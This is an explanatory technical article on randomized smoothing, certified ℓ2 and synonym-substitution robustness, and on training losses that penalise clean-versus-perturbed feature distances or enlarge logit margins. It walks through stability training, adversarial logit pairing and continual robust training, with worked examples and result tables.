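# Feature-distance and margin regularisation for robust smoothed classifiers

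## Background on smoothed classifiers and certified robustness

Feature-distance and margin regularisation are two ways of training a neural network so that a smoothed version of it resists small changes to its input. A smoothed classifier makes many randomly perturbed copies of an input, runs each copy through an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. A theorem converts the winning label's share of the vote into a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the result. The distance depends on how consistently the network labels perturbed inputs, so researchers have designed training losses to make the network more consistent.

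### Adversarial perturbations

An image classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) uses the usual definition of an adversarial example for a classifier f and an input x, which is a second input x′ within a small distance of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). Its illustration is a picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon once an attacker adds noise too faint for people to notice. Such noise is not random, because an attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute which direction of change in each pixel raises the network's error and then move every pixel a little that way.

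Researchers have used the losses in question against two kinds of perturbation. One is a small change to the pixel values of an image, with size measured by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale: on pixels that run from 0 to 255, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 (in units where the full range is 1) could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand pixels by 8. Half of that is often enough to bring an undefended modern classifier close to 0% accuracy, according to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

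The other kind of attack is synonym substitution, where the attacker may replace words in a text with entries from a fixed synonym table. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used such an attack to reduce the accuracy of an ordinary film review classifier, built on the language model BERT, from 91% to 20.1%. Trying every combination of substitutions in advance is infeasible, because a twenty-word sentence with five permitted choices for each word has about 95 trillion variants.

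Many early defences withstood the attacks their designers tried but failed against stronger ones. This is the main reason to want a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the label. In the terms of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), smoothing certificates are sound but not complete, which means that a certified input has a stable label, but an input the procedure declines to certify may have one too.

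### The parts of a network

*UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues) splits a text classifier into a module that turns words into vectors, a feature extractor, and a final linear layer, or head. An image network has the same structure without the first module. The feature extractor turns the input x into a vector z, the representation, which has 768 entries in the paper's BERT model. The head multiplies z by a matrix and adds a constant to give each class c a score s_c(x), called its logit. The base classifier f returns the class with the highest logit.

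For an input x whose correct class is y, the logit margin is

m(x, y) = s_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of s_c(x),

the correct class's score minus the best score of any other class. If a network gives "cat" 4.1, "dog" 3.2 and "ship" −1.0, the margin is 0.9 for a picture of a cat and −0.9 for a picture of a dog. The margin is positive when the network is right and zero or negative when it is wrong, which is also the convention in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025).

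The word "margin" has other meanings in related work. *MMA Training* (2018) uses it for a distance in input space, the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error. Carlini and colleagues use it for a gap between two class probabilities under noise. A network can have a large logit margin and a tiny input-space margin if its logits change steeply with the input.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

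Randomized smoothing is the construction of a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. With Gaussian noise, the definition of Cohen and colleagues is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The last expression means that each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise level σ is a hyperparameter that stays the same for every input. The construction does not depend on how f works internally, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

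Earlier work had proved guarantees for classifiers of this form, but loose ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tight version. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The number R is the certified radius.

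Most papers use a simpler form. All the classes other than the winner share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B cannot exceed that amount. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B, and using the symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier gives the winning label to 90% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. At 99% it is about 1.16, and at 99.9% about 1.55. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds about 0.38 to the radius, more than half of what going from 50% to 90% adds.

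The simpler form never gives a larger radius than the full one, and it certifies no radius when p_A is 0.5 or less. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the full form can still certify such inputs. For example, it gives a radius of about 0.18 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20.

The votes on randomly perturbed copies of x can give a guarantee against deliberate changes to x. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and moving x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Most of the votes come from the shared region, so the vote shares cannot change by much.

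The proof makes "much" exact by looking for the worst base classifier that fits the known facts. In the two-class case the only known fact is that f gives the winning label to a share p_A of the cloud around x. An adversarial designer of f would put all the losing votes where the moved cloud gains the most weight. The arrangement that does this is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the winning label on the near side and the other label beyond it. For that classifier the winning share after the move is

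Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a perturbation of length 0.3 reduces the share to about 75% at worst. At length 0.64 the share reaches 50%, and the guarantee runs out.

R is the largest radius that the vote probabilities alone can guarantee, because a flat-boundary classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer just beyond R. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels, and R equals the true distance to the boundary. Real networks have curved boundaries, and the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, even though the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

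### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice the certificate rests on a sample. The procedure of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which they call CERTIFY, has these steps:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run them through f, and take the most common label as the guess for the winner.
2. Draw a much larger fresh set of n copies (100,000) and count how many receive that label.
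3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a number that lies below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α. They set α = 0.001 and use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for proportions.
4. If the bound exceeds 0.5, return the label with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses a fresh set of samples because reusing the first would bias the count towards whichever label happened to be most common in it. The resulting guarantee is statistical. For each input, CERTIFY has at most an α chance of returning a radius within which g is not stable.

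Using a bound instead of the raw share reduces the radius, but less so as n grows. Suppose 90% of the copies get the winning label and σ = 0.5. With 100,000 samples, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 1,000 samples, the radius falls to roughly 0.55.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius, even for a perfect classifier. If all n copies receive the same label, the true p_A might still be slightly below 1. The best available lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest certifiable radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, this is about 0.75 with 100 samples, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 100,000, so using 1,000 times as many samples less than triples the radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, put the maximum for the standard 100,000 samples at about 3.8σ.

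The method's main practical drawback is the computation it requires. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, took Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without certifying it took them 0.15 seconds, because a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image usually settles the label. In late 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues still treat about 2,000 network runs per input as normal for a certificate. They propose a method that needs less computation but replaces the guarantee for each input with a bound on the average rate of false approvals.

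Sampling also explains why the simpler radius formula is popular, since that formula requires a bound on only one probability. The full formula requires bounds on several at once, and Delattre and colleagues show that a valid procedure has to divide the permitted risk α among them. If α is divided equally among a thousand classes, each bound becomes very loose. Delattre and colleagues propose grouping the unlikely classes together to make the bounds somewhat tighter.

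### Gaussian training

The theorem holds for any base classifier, however inaccurate. A network trained only on clean images is usually close to useless under the noise, because noise at the relevant levels moves images so far from the training data that clean and noisy images hardly overlap. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has about 150,000 pixel values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194. Almost every noisy copy lies near that distance from the original, while the radius being certified is around 1.

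Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured how much accuracy a smoothed classifier loses when its base network is trained in the standard way instead of on noisy images. In their comparison at radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the classifier with the standard base network labelled 10% of the original test images correctly, no better than guessing, against 77% for the one trained on noisy images. The shares both correct and certified at that radius were 7% and 59%. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, those shares were 4% and 52%.

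The standard remedy is Gaussian training: add fresh noise to every training image and otherwise train as usual. In symbols, it minimises the average of

(1/m) Σᵢ L(x + δᵢ; y), with each δᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

over the training pairs (x, y). Here m is the number of noisy copies per image and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

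Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter give a mathematical reason for Gaussian training. The ideal objective is to maximise the logarithm of P(f(x + ε) = y), the chance that a noisy copy gets the correct label. That chance is an average of zeros and ones, which gives training no usable gradient. Replacing each zero or one with the network's softmax probability (the logits rescaled into positive numbers that sum to 1) gives a smooth approximation. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the negative cross-entropy on noisy copies, which Gaussian training raises, is a lower bound on the approximate objective. Gaussian training works best when the training noise matches the σ of the vote, and in their experiments too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

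Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that Gaussian training requires more computation and may reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Salman, Sun and their co-authors instead left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it.

The loss could also be improved, because it scores each noisy copy separately and never compares it with the original. A noisy copy gets the correct label exactly when its logit margin is positive, so P(f(x + ε) = y) equals P(m(x + ε, y) > 0). Noise removes a vote for the correct label when it moves the representation far enough to reduce the margin to zero or below. A training loss can therefore be designed to reduce this movement or to increase the margin.

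### Four kinds of accuracy

Smoothing makes it necessary to keep four measurements apart:

- Base accuracy is the accuracy of the base classifier f on unperturbed inputs, with one run of the network per input.
- Accuracy on noisy inputs is the share of randomly perturbed copies that f labels correctly.
- Smoothed accuracy is the accuracy of the vote g on original inputs, with no radius required.
- Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that g labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. For text, the requirement is a certificate against the stated set of substitutions.

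Accuracy on noisy inputs and smoothed accuracy can differ a lot. If ten images in two classes each have 60% of their noisy copies labelled correctly, accuracy on noisy inputs is 60%, but smoothed accuracy is 100% because the correct label wins every majority vote. At σ = 0.5, though, each certified radius is only about 0.13. If instead six images have all their noisy copies labelled correctly and the other four have none, accuracy on noisy inputs is still 60%, but smoothed accuracy drops to 60%, and the six correctly classified images have certified radii as large as the number of noise samples allows.

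A certificate also does not show whether the label is correct. In one ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of images at radius 0.14, but certified accuracy was 56.08%, so about 14% of the images were certified with the wrong label.

Certified accuracy is really a curve, because it falls as r grows. These are the results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 after Gaussian training, in per cent:

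| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The column for radius 0 shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. The zeros in the upper rows appear because the finite number of noise samples limits the radius that can be certified. Many papers summarise the curve by the average certified radius, which counts wrongly labelled inputs as zero.

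Base accuracy does not appear in the table, and papers often use "clean accuracy" for both base and smoothed accuracy. Carlini and colleagues use the phrase for a standard classifier run on clean images and again for their smoothed system. On ImageNet, the classifier alone scores 88.6%. The smoothed system, which adds a denoiser, scores 82.8% on original images and has a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5. In *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues call the plain BERT model's 91% its clean accuracy, but also use "clean" for a smoothed text network that scores 88.09%. Sun and colleagues use the phrase only for smoothed accuracy, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter call "standard accuracy". A training loss can raise one of these numbers and lower the other, so a reported gain in "clean accuracy" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether it was measured by running the network once on the original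 input or by taking a vote.

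## Penalising the distance between clean and perturbed representations

A distance penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the network's output for a perturbed input moves away from its output for the original. Gaussian training omits this comparison between a noisy copy and its original.

### One training step

The basic recipe comes from Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*. For an input x with label y, one step of training goes as follows:

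1. Perturb x to make a second input x′, for example by adding fresh Gaussian noise.
2. Run both through the same network and record the output of a chosen layer, z for x and z′ for x′.
3. Compute the usual classification loss and the distance D(z, z′).
4. Add the distance to the loss with a weight λ, compute the gradient of the sum, and update the network.

In symbols, the step reduces

L(x; y) + λD(z, z′),

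where L is the cross-entropy loss and λ is a hyperparameter that sets the strength of the penalty. Some later versions compute L on x′, or on both inputs.

Suppose the chosen layer is the logits, and the network gives "cat", "dog" and "ship" the scores 4.1, 3.2 and −1.0 for a picture of a cat, but 3.5, 3.6 and −0.9 for a noisy copy. The classification loss on the original is about 0.35. The scores differ by (−0.6, 0.4, 0.1), which has length 0.73, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 0.36. The logit margin has fallen from 0.9 to −0.1, so the noisy copy no longer counts as a vote for "cat".

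A logit margin is the difference between two logits, so it can change by at most √2 times the ℓ2 distance between the clean and perturbed logits. An input with a margin of 0.9 therefore keeps its label as long as its logits move by less than 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64.

The average logit distance gives a rough lower bound on the certified radius. Let m be the margin on the original input and a the average distance between its logits and those of its noisy copies. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average at most 1/k of the time), the base classifier mislabels at most a fraction √2a/m of the noisy copies. With m = 3 and a = 0.2, at least 90.6% of the copies get the correct label, and at σ = 0.5 the certified radius is at least 0.66. The true radius is usually larger because the inequality is loose. The bound depends on the ratio a/m, so a small distance guarantees little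 if the margin is also small.

The second input needs its own pass through the network, which roughly doubles the computation in each training step. Prediction needs no extra computation because the penalty is used only during training. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation by training normally first and then fine-tuning only the last fully connected layers with the penalty. They report that this worked as well as applying the penalty to the whole network from the start.

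### Which perturbation

Random noise takes the least compute, since one draw gives one perturbed copy. For text, the equivalent is to replace words with random entries from the synonym table. An adversarial search for the most damaging copy takes the most compute. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the permitted region, takes small steps that increase the loss, and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly ten times as much compute.

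*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the two options as versions of one penalty. The adversarial version uses the largest distance that PGD finds among small perturbations, and the random version uses the average distance over much larger Gaussian noise. The average is the natural target for a smoothed classifier because p_A is also an average over Gaussian noise. The largest distance matters more for a network that has to resist attacks without a vote over noisy copies of the input.

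### Which layer

Because the head is linear, the distance between logits is at most the distance between representations multiplied by the norm of the head's matrix W. This norm is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If it is not too large, a small distance between representations guarantees a small distance between logits.

Two inputs can have identical logits but different representations. For example, if the head uses only the first of two features, inputs with representations (1, 0) and (1, 5) get the same logits even though their representations are 5 apart. A penalty on the logits does not affect this difference, while a penalty on the representation makes the network remove it. The representation penalty is therefore stricter, and some of the differences it removes may do no harm to the vote.

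Results are mixed on whether penalising representations or logits works better. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, found that penalising representations could reduce base accuracy less than penalising logits, and that it worked best when applied to several of the network's later layers at once. The continual-training experiments described below had the opposite result for base accuracy.

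### Which measure

The ℓ2 distance and its square are both smallest when the two outputs coincide, but their gradients differ. If d = z′ − z, the gradient of the ℓ2 distance with respect to z′ is d divided by its own length, so it has length 1 whenever the outputs differ. The gradient of the squared distance is 2d, which shrinks as the outputs get closer.

| Pair | d | Distance | Gradient of ℓ2 | Gradient of squared ℓ2 |
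|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8), length 1 | (6, 8), length 10 |
| Near | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | (0.6, 0.8), length 1 | (0.06, 0.08), length 0.1 |

With the squared distance, the gradient grows with the gap, so a pair 5 apart has a gradient 100 times as large as a pair 0.05 apart. A few badly disturbed inputs can therefore dominate a batch, while pairs that are already close barely move. With the plain distance, the gradient is the same size for every pair, which keeps closing small gaps but can overshoot. If the representation could move freely in steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the plain distance would carry the near pair past its target to 0.05 on the other side, while the squared distance would reduce the gap to 0.04. The far pair would go from 5 to 4.9 under the plain distance and to 4 under the squared one. The two gradients are the same size at a distance of 0.5.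 Choosing between them requires experiment, and researchers have also compared norms in text classifiers.

Both measures also depend on scale. A network can halve every logit, which halves the ℓ2 distance and quarters its square, without changing any label or the ratio of distance to margin. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) shows this dependence explicitly by factoring a shared scale out of the logits. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, does not depend on scale. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in ℓ2 but have a cosine distance of zero. Waseda and colleagues use cosine distance with λ set to 30 or 100, depending on the network, while penalties on ℓ2 distances often use values around 0.5 or 1. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it was used with.

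When the outputs are class probabilities, a common measure is the cross-entropy between the clean and the perturbed prediction. Cross-entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, plus the entropy of the clean prediction. If both predictions are 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, the KL divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 0.33. Training can therefore keep lowering a cross-entropy penalty after the two predictions agree, by making both more confident.

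### One moving copy or two

In its plain form, the penalty sends gradients to both the clean representation z and the perturbed representation z′. For example, if z = 0, z′ = 1 and the penalty is the squared distance, a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves z to 0.2 and z′ to 0.8. With a stop-gradient on z, the same step directly moves only z′, though z may still shift a little because the two inputs share the network's weights. Waseda and colleagues apply the stop-gradient to the clean representation so that a good representation is not pulled towards a damaged one. In their experiments, this reduced conflict between the penalty and the classification loss.

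The penalty can use a target other than the clean copy. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) pulls the predictions for several noisy copies of an input towards their mean. With a single copy the penalty would be zero, because the copy would be its own mean, but two copies were enough in the experiments. Other losses pull together inputs of the same class instead of an input and its copy.

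### Stability training

Zheng and colleagues at Google designed stability training to handle accidental damage to images. Compressing, shrinking or cropping a photograph barely changes how it looks but can change a network's output a great deal. For two neighbouring video frames that looked the same, a leading classifier gave the class "fox" scores of 27% and 63%.

They computed the classification loss on the original image only and used the noisy copy only for the distance penalty. Ordinary training on noisy images had hurt performance on an image-ranking task, where the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. With the distance penalty, the score was 7,368. The representations also became more stable. Among 650,000 images, each paired with a compressed copy, the share of pairs whose representations were less than 0.1 apart rose from 76% to 86%. Shrinking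 the representations could not have produced this, because the network rescaled each one to length 1.

For classification they used the cross-entropy measure. On ImageNet, base accuracy was 77.9% with the penalty and 77.8% without it, a difference well within the statistical error of 0.3 points. On heavily compressed images, the penalty raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%. Training had perturbed images only with Gaussian noise, so the gain carried over to a new kind of distortion. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later compared the method with training directly on distorted images. Stability training matched or beat that alternative for specific distortions, performed better on distortions absent from training, and was less sensitive to its hyperparameters.

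None of this work addresses attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) connected stability training to adversarial robustness by also adding Gaussian noise at prediction time and taking a vote. They proved a certificate that depends on the two largest vote shares, and used stability training to widen the gap between them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tighter certificate soon afterwards.

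On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' classifier had a certified accuracy of 65.6% for perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.14 and labelled 80.5% of original images correctly. The strongest rival certified method scored 58.7% and 68.8%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the rival had higher certified accuracy at length 1.58 (74.6% against 69.0%) but labelled far fewer original images correctly (81.4% against 98.9%). The rival did not use smoothing, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty, but Li and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy with and without stability training and found a clear improvement over Gaussian training. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) also reports higher certified accuracy from stability training than from training on noisy images alone, for perturbations measured by the sum of absolute pixel differences.

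Noise was still essential at prediction time. When Li and colleagues removed it, attacks on the stability-trained network succeeded, and they explicitly do not claim that stability training alone provides robustness.

Jeong and Shin later found that pulling noisy copies towards their mean gave significantly better certified robustness than the loss of Li and colleagues. They attribute this to the greater flexibility of their approach. Stability training makes the network classify the original image correctly and then match that prediction on the noisy copies, while the vote uses only noisy copies. A penalty based on the clean input therefore adds a requirement that the certificate does not need, though it may be useful to someone who also wants high base accuracy.

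### Adversarial logit pairing

Replacing the random noise with an adversarial search gives adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed as a defence that works without a vote. They started from adversarial training, which trains a network on the altered images that PGD finds. Adversarial training teaches a network that an image and its altered version have the same label, but not that the two are more alike than any other two images of that class. Their loss adds

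λ × the average of D(s(x), s(x′)),

where s(x) is the vector of logits, x′ is the altered image and D is what they call an L² loss. The attacker could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, which was 16 on the scale of 0 to 255 for ImageNet.

The largest apparent gain was on ImageNet, where the paper's own adversarially trained network labelled 3.9% of attacked images correctly and adding the pairing term raised this to 27.9%. The attacks on ImageNet used at most ten steps. The gains on smaller datasets were modest, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

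As a control, Kannan and colleagues paired the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. This too appeared to give high robustness on MNIST and SVHN, which was a reason for caution, because making two different images' logits similar has no obvious connection with resisting small changes to either image. They suspected that the penalty was simply making the logits smaller, and found that penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing, scored even better on MNIST.

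Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran a longer attack on the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. Plots of the loss around individual images showed that pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lower near the original image, so gradient steps took longer to increase the loss. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

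In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks and varied the attack more widely. In the table, the default attack is a single PGD run of 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The strongest attack takes 200 steps from each of 10,000 random starts on MNIST, and 400 steps from each of 100 random starts on the other datasets. "Mixed training" means adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images. All figures are percentages of images labelled correctly.

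| Dataset | Training | No attack | Default attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pairing of random clean images | 98.8 | 62.4 | 4.1 |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Mixed training | 99.1 | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| MNIST | Mixed training with adversarial pairing | 98.3 | 97.2 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed training | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
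| CIFAR-10 | Mixed training with adversarial pairing | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mixed training | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mixed training with adversarial pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |

The variants that need little compute provide almost no robustness. Adversarial pairing may provide a little, but it lowers base accuracy by one to three points. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so the gain of 1.7 points on MNIST could be chance, while the gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are less likely to be. When training on Tiny ImageNet used only attacked images, pairing added just 0.2 points under the strongest attack and lowered base accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would remove the remaining gains.

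The failure occurs because the penalty measures only the distance that a search finds. The relevant quantity is the largest distance between the logits of x and those of any permitted x′, and the search gives only a lower bound on it. Training can reduce the measured distance either by making the network stable or by shaping the loss surface so that the search gets stuck, so a small distance under a weak attack does not show that the network is stable.

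Measuring the distance under random noise requires no search, unlike measuring it under adversarial perturbations, and the average over fresh samples is an unbiased estimate of the true average. A small average still does not bound the worst case unless a theorem connects them. For a smoothed classifier, the certificate uses the vote count under noise to guarantee that the prediction stays the same within some radius. Anyone can therefore check whether a penalty helped by comparing certificates, without relying on the value of the penalty.

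### Regularised continual robust training

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) use the adversarial version of the penalty with a different aim and stronger tests than earlier work. They consider a defender who trains against one kind of attack, learns of another after deployment, and has to update the network quickly without losing its resistance to the first. Their penalty is the largest ℓ2 distance between clean and attacked logits, approximated with a single search step. They use no smoothing, so they report a base classifier's accuracy under attack, not certificates.

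Their main theorem compares the average losses L₁ and L₂ that two attacks cause, where L₁ is the larger. For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × (average over the examples of d₁ + d₂) + M₂√(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances that the first and second attack can move an example's logits. The constant M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and M₂ is the largest value the loss can take. In the proof, the difference in loss between two attacked copies is at most M₁ times the distance between their logits. That distance is at most d₁ + d₂, because the copies' logits are within d₁ and d₂ of the clean input's logits. The last term covers the error from using a sample, and is about 0.014 with n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and M₂ = 1. A corollary gives the same bound with the logit distances replaced by distances between representations,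 multiplied by a norm of the head's matrix.

The bound explains why a penalty against one attack could help with another, but it limits only the gap between two losses, not the losses themselves. A network that gave every input the same logits would have a gap of zero and still be useless. The bound also requires the true maximum distances, while the search in training finds only lower estimates, as with logit pairing. Finally, it requires a loss that is bounded and changes gradually. The error rate doesn't qualify because it jumps when a predicted label changes, and cross-entropy qualifies only if the logits are bounded, since it otherwise has no upper limit.

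Dai and colleagues tested the penalty by training CIFAR-10 networks against a single attack and evaluating them on twelve, including spatial warping, colour shifts and simulated snow. They also tried replacing the search with Gaussian or uniform noise. They highlight changes of at least one percentage point, and the last two columns count those changes among the eleven attacks not used in training.

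| Attack in training | Penalty | Base accuracy (%) | Accuracy on that attack (%) | Other attacks: accuracy up | Other attacks: accuracy down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.08 | 70.02 | – | – |
| ℓ2 | Adversarial | 89.57 | 70.29 | 8 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian noise | 86.89 | 68.19 | 10 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Uniform noise | 88.34 | 66.66 | 7 | 2 |
| Largest pixel change | None | 85.53 | 50.98 | – | – |
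| Largest pixel change | Adversarial | 83.18 | 51.47 | 4 | 3 |
| Largest pixel change | Gaussian noise | 80.65 | 46.12 | 5 | 2 |
| Largest pixel change | Uniform noise | 78.04 | 40.59 | 4 | 5 |

Every penalty lowered base accuracy by more than one percentage point. The noise penalties lowered it most and also reduced accuracy on the attack used in training, which the adversarial penalty left about the same. Some gains on other attacks were large. With ℓ2 training, the adversarial penalty raised accuracy under spatial warping from 0.79% to 17.44% and under colour shifts from 33.69% to 51.04%, but the model still classified only 5.94% of images correctly under all twelve attacks, up from 0.10%.

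Fine-tuning on a new attack gave a different pattern. When a network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks was then fine-tuned only on spatial warping, its accuracy on ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the adversarial penalty in both stages, it fell from 69.84% to 62.22%. Base accuracy after fine-tuning was also higher with the penalty (87.24% against 80.89%), although the penalised network had started lower.

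This benefit to base accuracy did not always appear. Dai and colleagues tested 144 pairs of attacks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using the penalty only during fine-tuning lowered base accuracy, although it usually raised the share of images still classified correctly under both attacks, by as much as 8.66 points. Using uniform noise only during fine-tuning reduced robustness for many pairs, while using it only in the first stage raised base accuracy after fine-tuning by more than a point for several starting attacks. The adversarial penalty generally brought no improvement on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

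They also applied the penalty to the representation instead of the logits. In the first stage of training, against ℓ2 attacks, base accuracy was 91.17% without either penalty, 89.43% with the logit penalty and 83.7% with the representation penalty. After fine-tuning on three further attacks, the logit version had a base accuracy of 87.62% and classified 34.92% of images correctly under all four attacks. Two strengths of the representation penalty gave base accuracies of 84.78% and 83.94%, with 36.3% and 37.15% of images classified correctly under all four attacks. Compared with the logit penalty, the representation penalty therefore raised robustness by about two points and lowered base accuracy by three or four. The comparison is not exact, because λ was larger for the representations and the two distances are on different scales.

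## Enlarging the margin to the decision boundary

A distance penalty limits how far noise moves a representation. Whether that movement changes the predicted label also depends on how far the representation was from a decision boundary, the set of points where two classes have equal scores. Another family of losses is designed to increase that distance.

### How far a representation can move

The head gives class c the score s_c(z) = w_c · z + b_c, where w_c is its weight vector for that class and b_c is a constant. If noise moves the representation from z to z′, the correct class y then leads a rival class j by

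s_y(z′) − s_j(z′) = s_y(z) − s_j(z) + (w_y − w_j) · (z′ − z).

The last term is most negative when z moves directly against w_y − w_j, where it equals −‖w_y − w_j‖ ‖z′ − z‖. Class y therefore stays ahead of j whenever

‖z′ − z‖ < (s_y(z) − s_j(z)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

If this holds for every rival j, the label stays the same. With a score gap of 3 and a weight difference of norm 2, the tolerance is 1.5. A move of exactly 1.5 straight towards the boundary produces a tie, so the tolerance cannot be larger.

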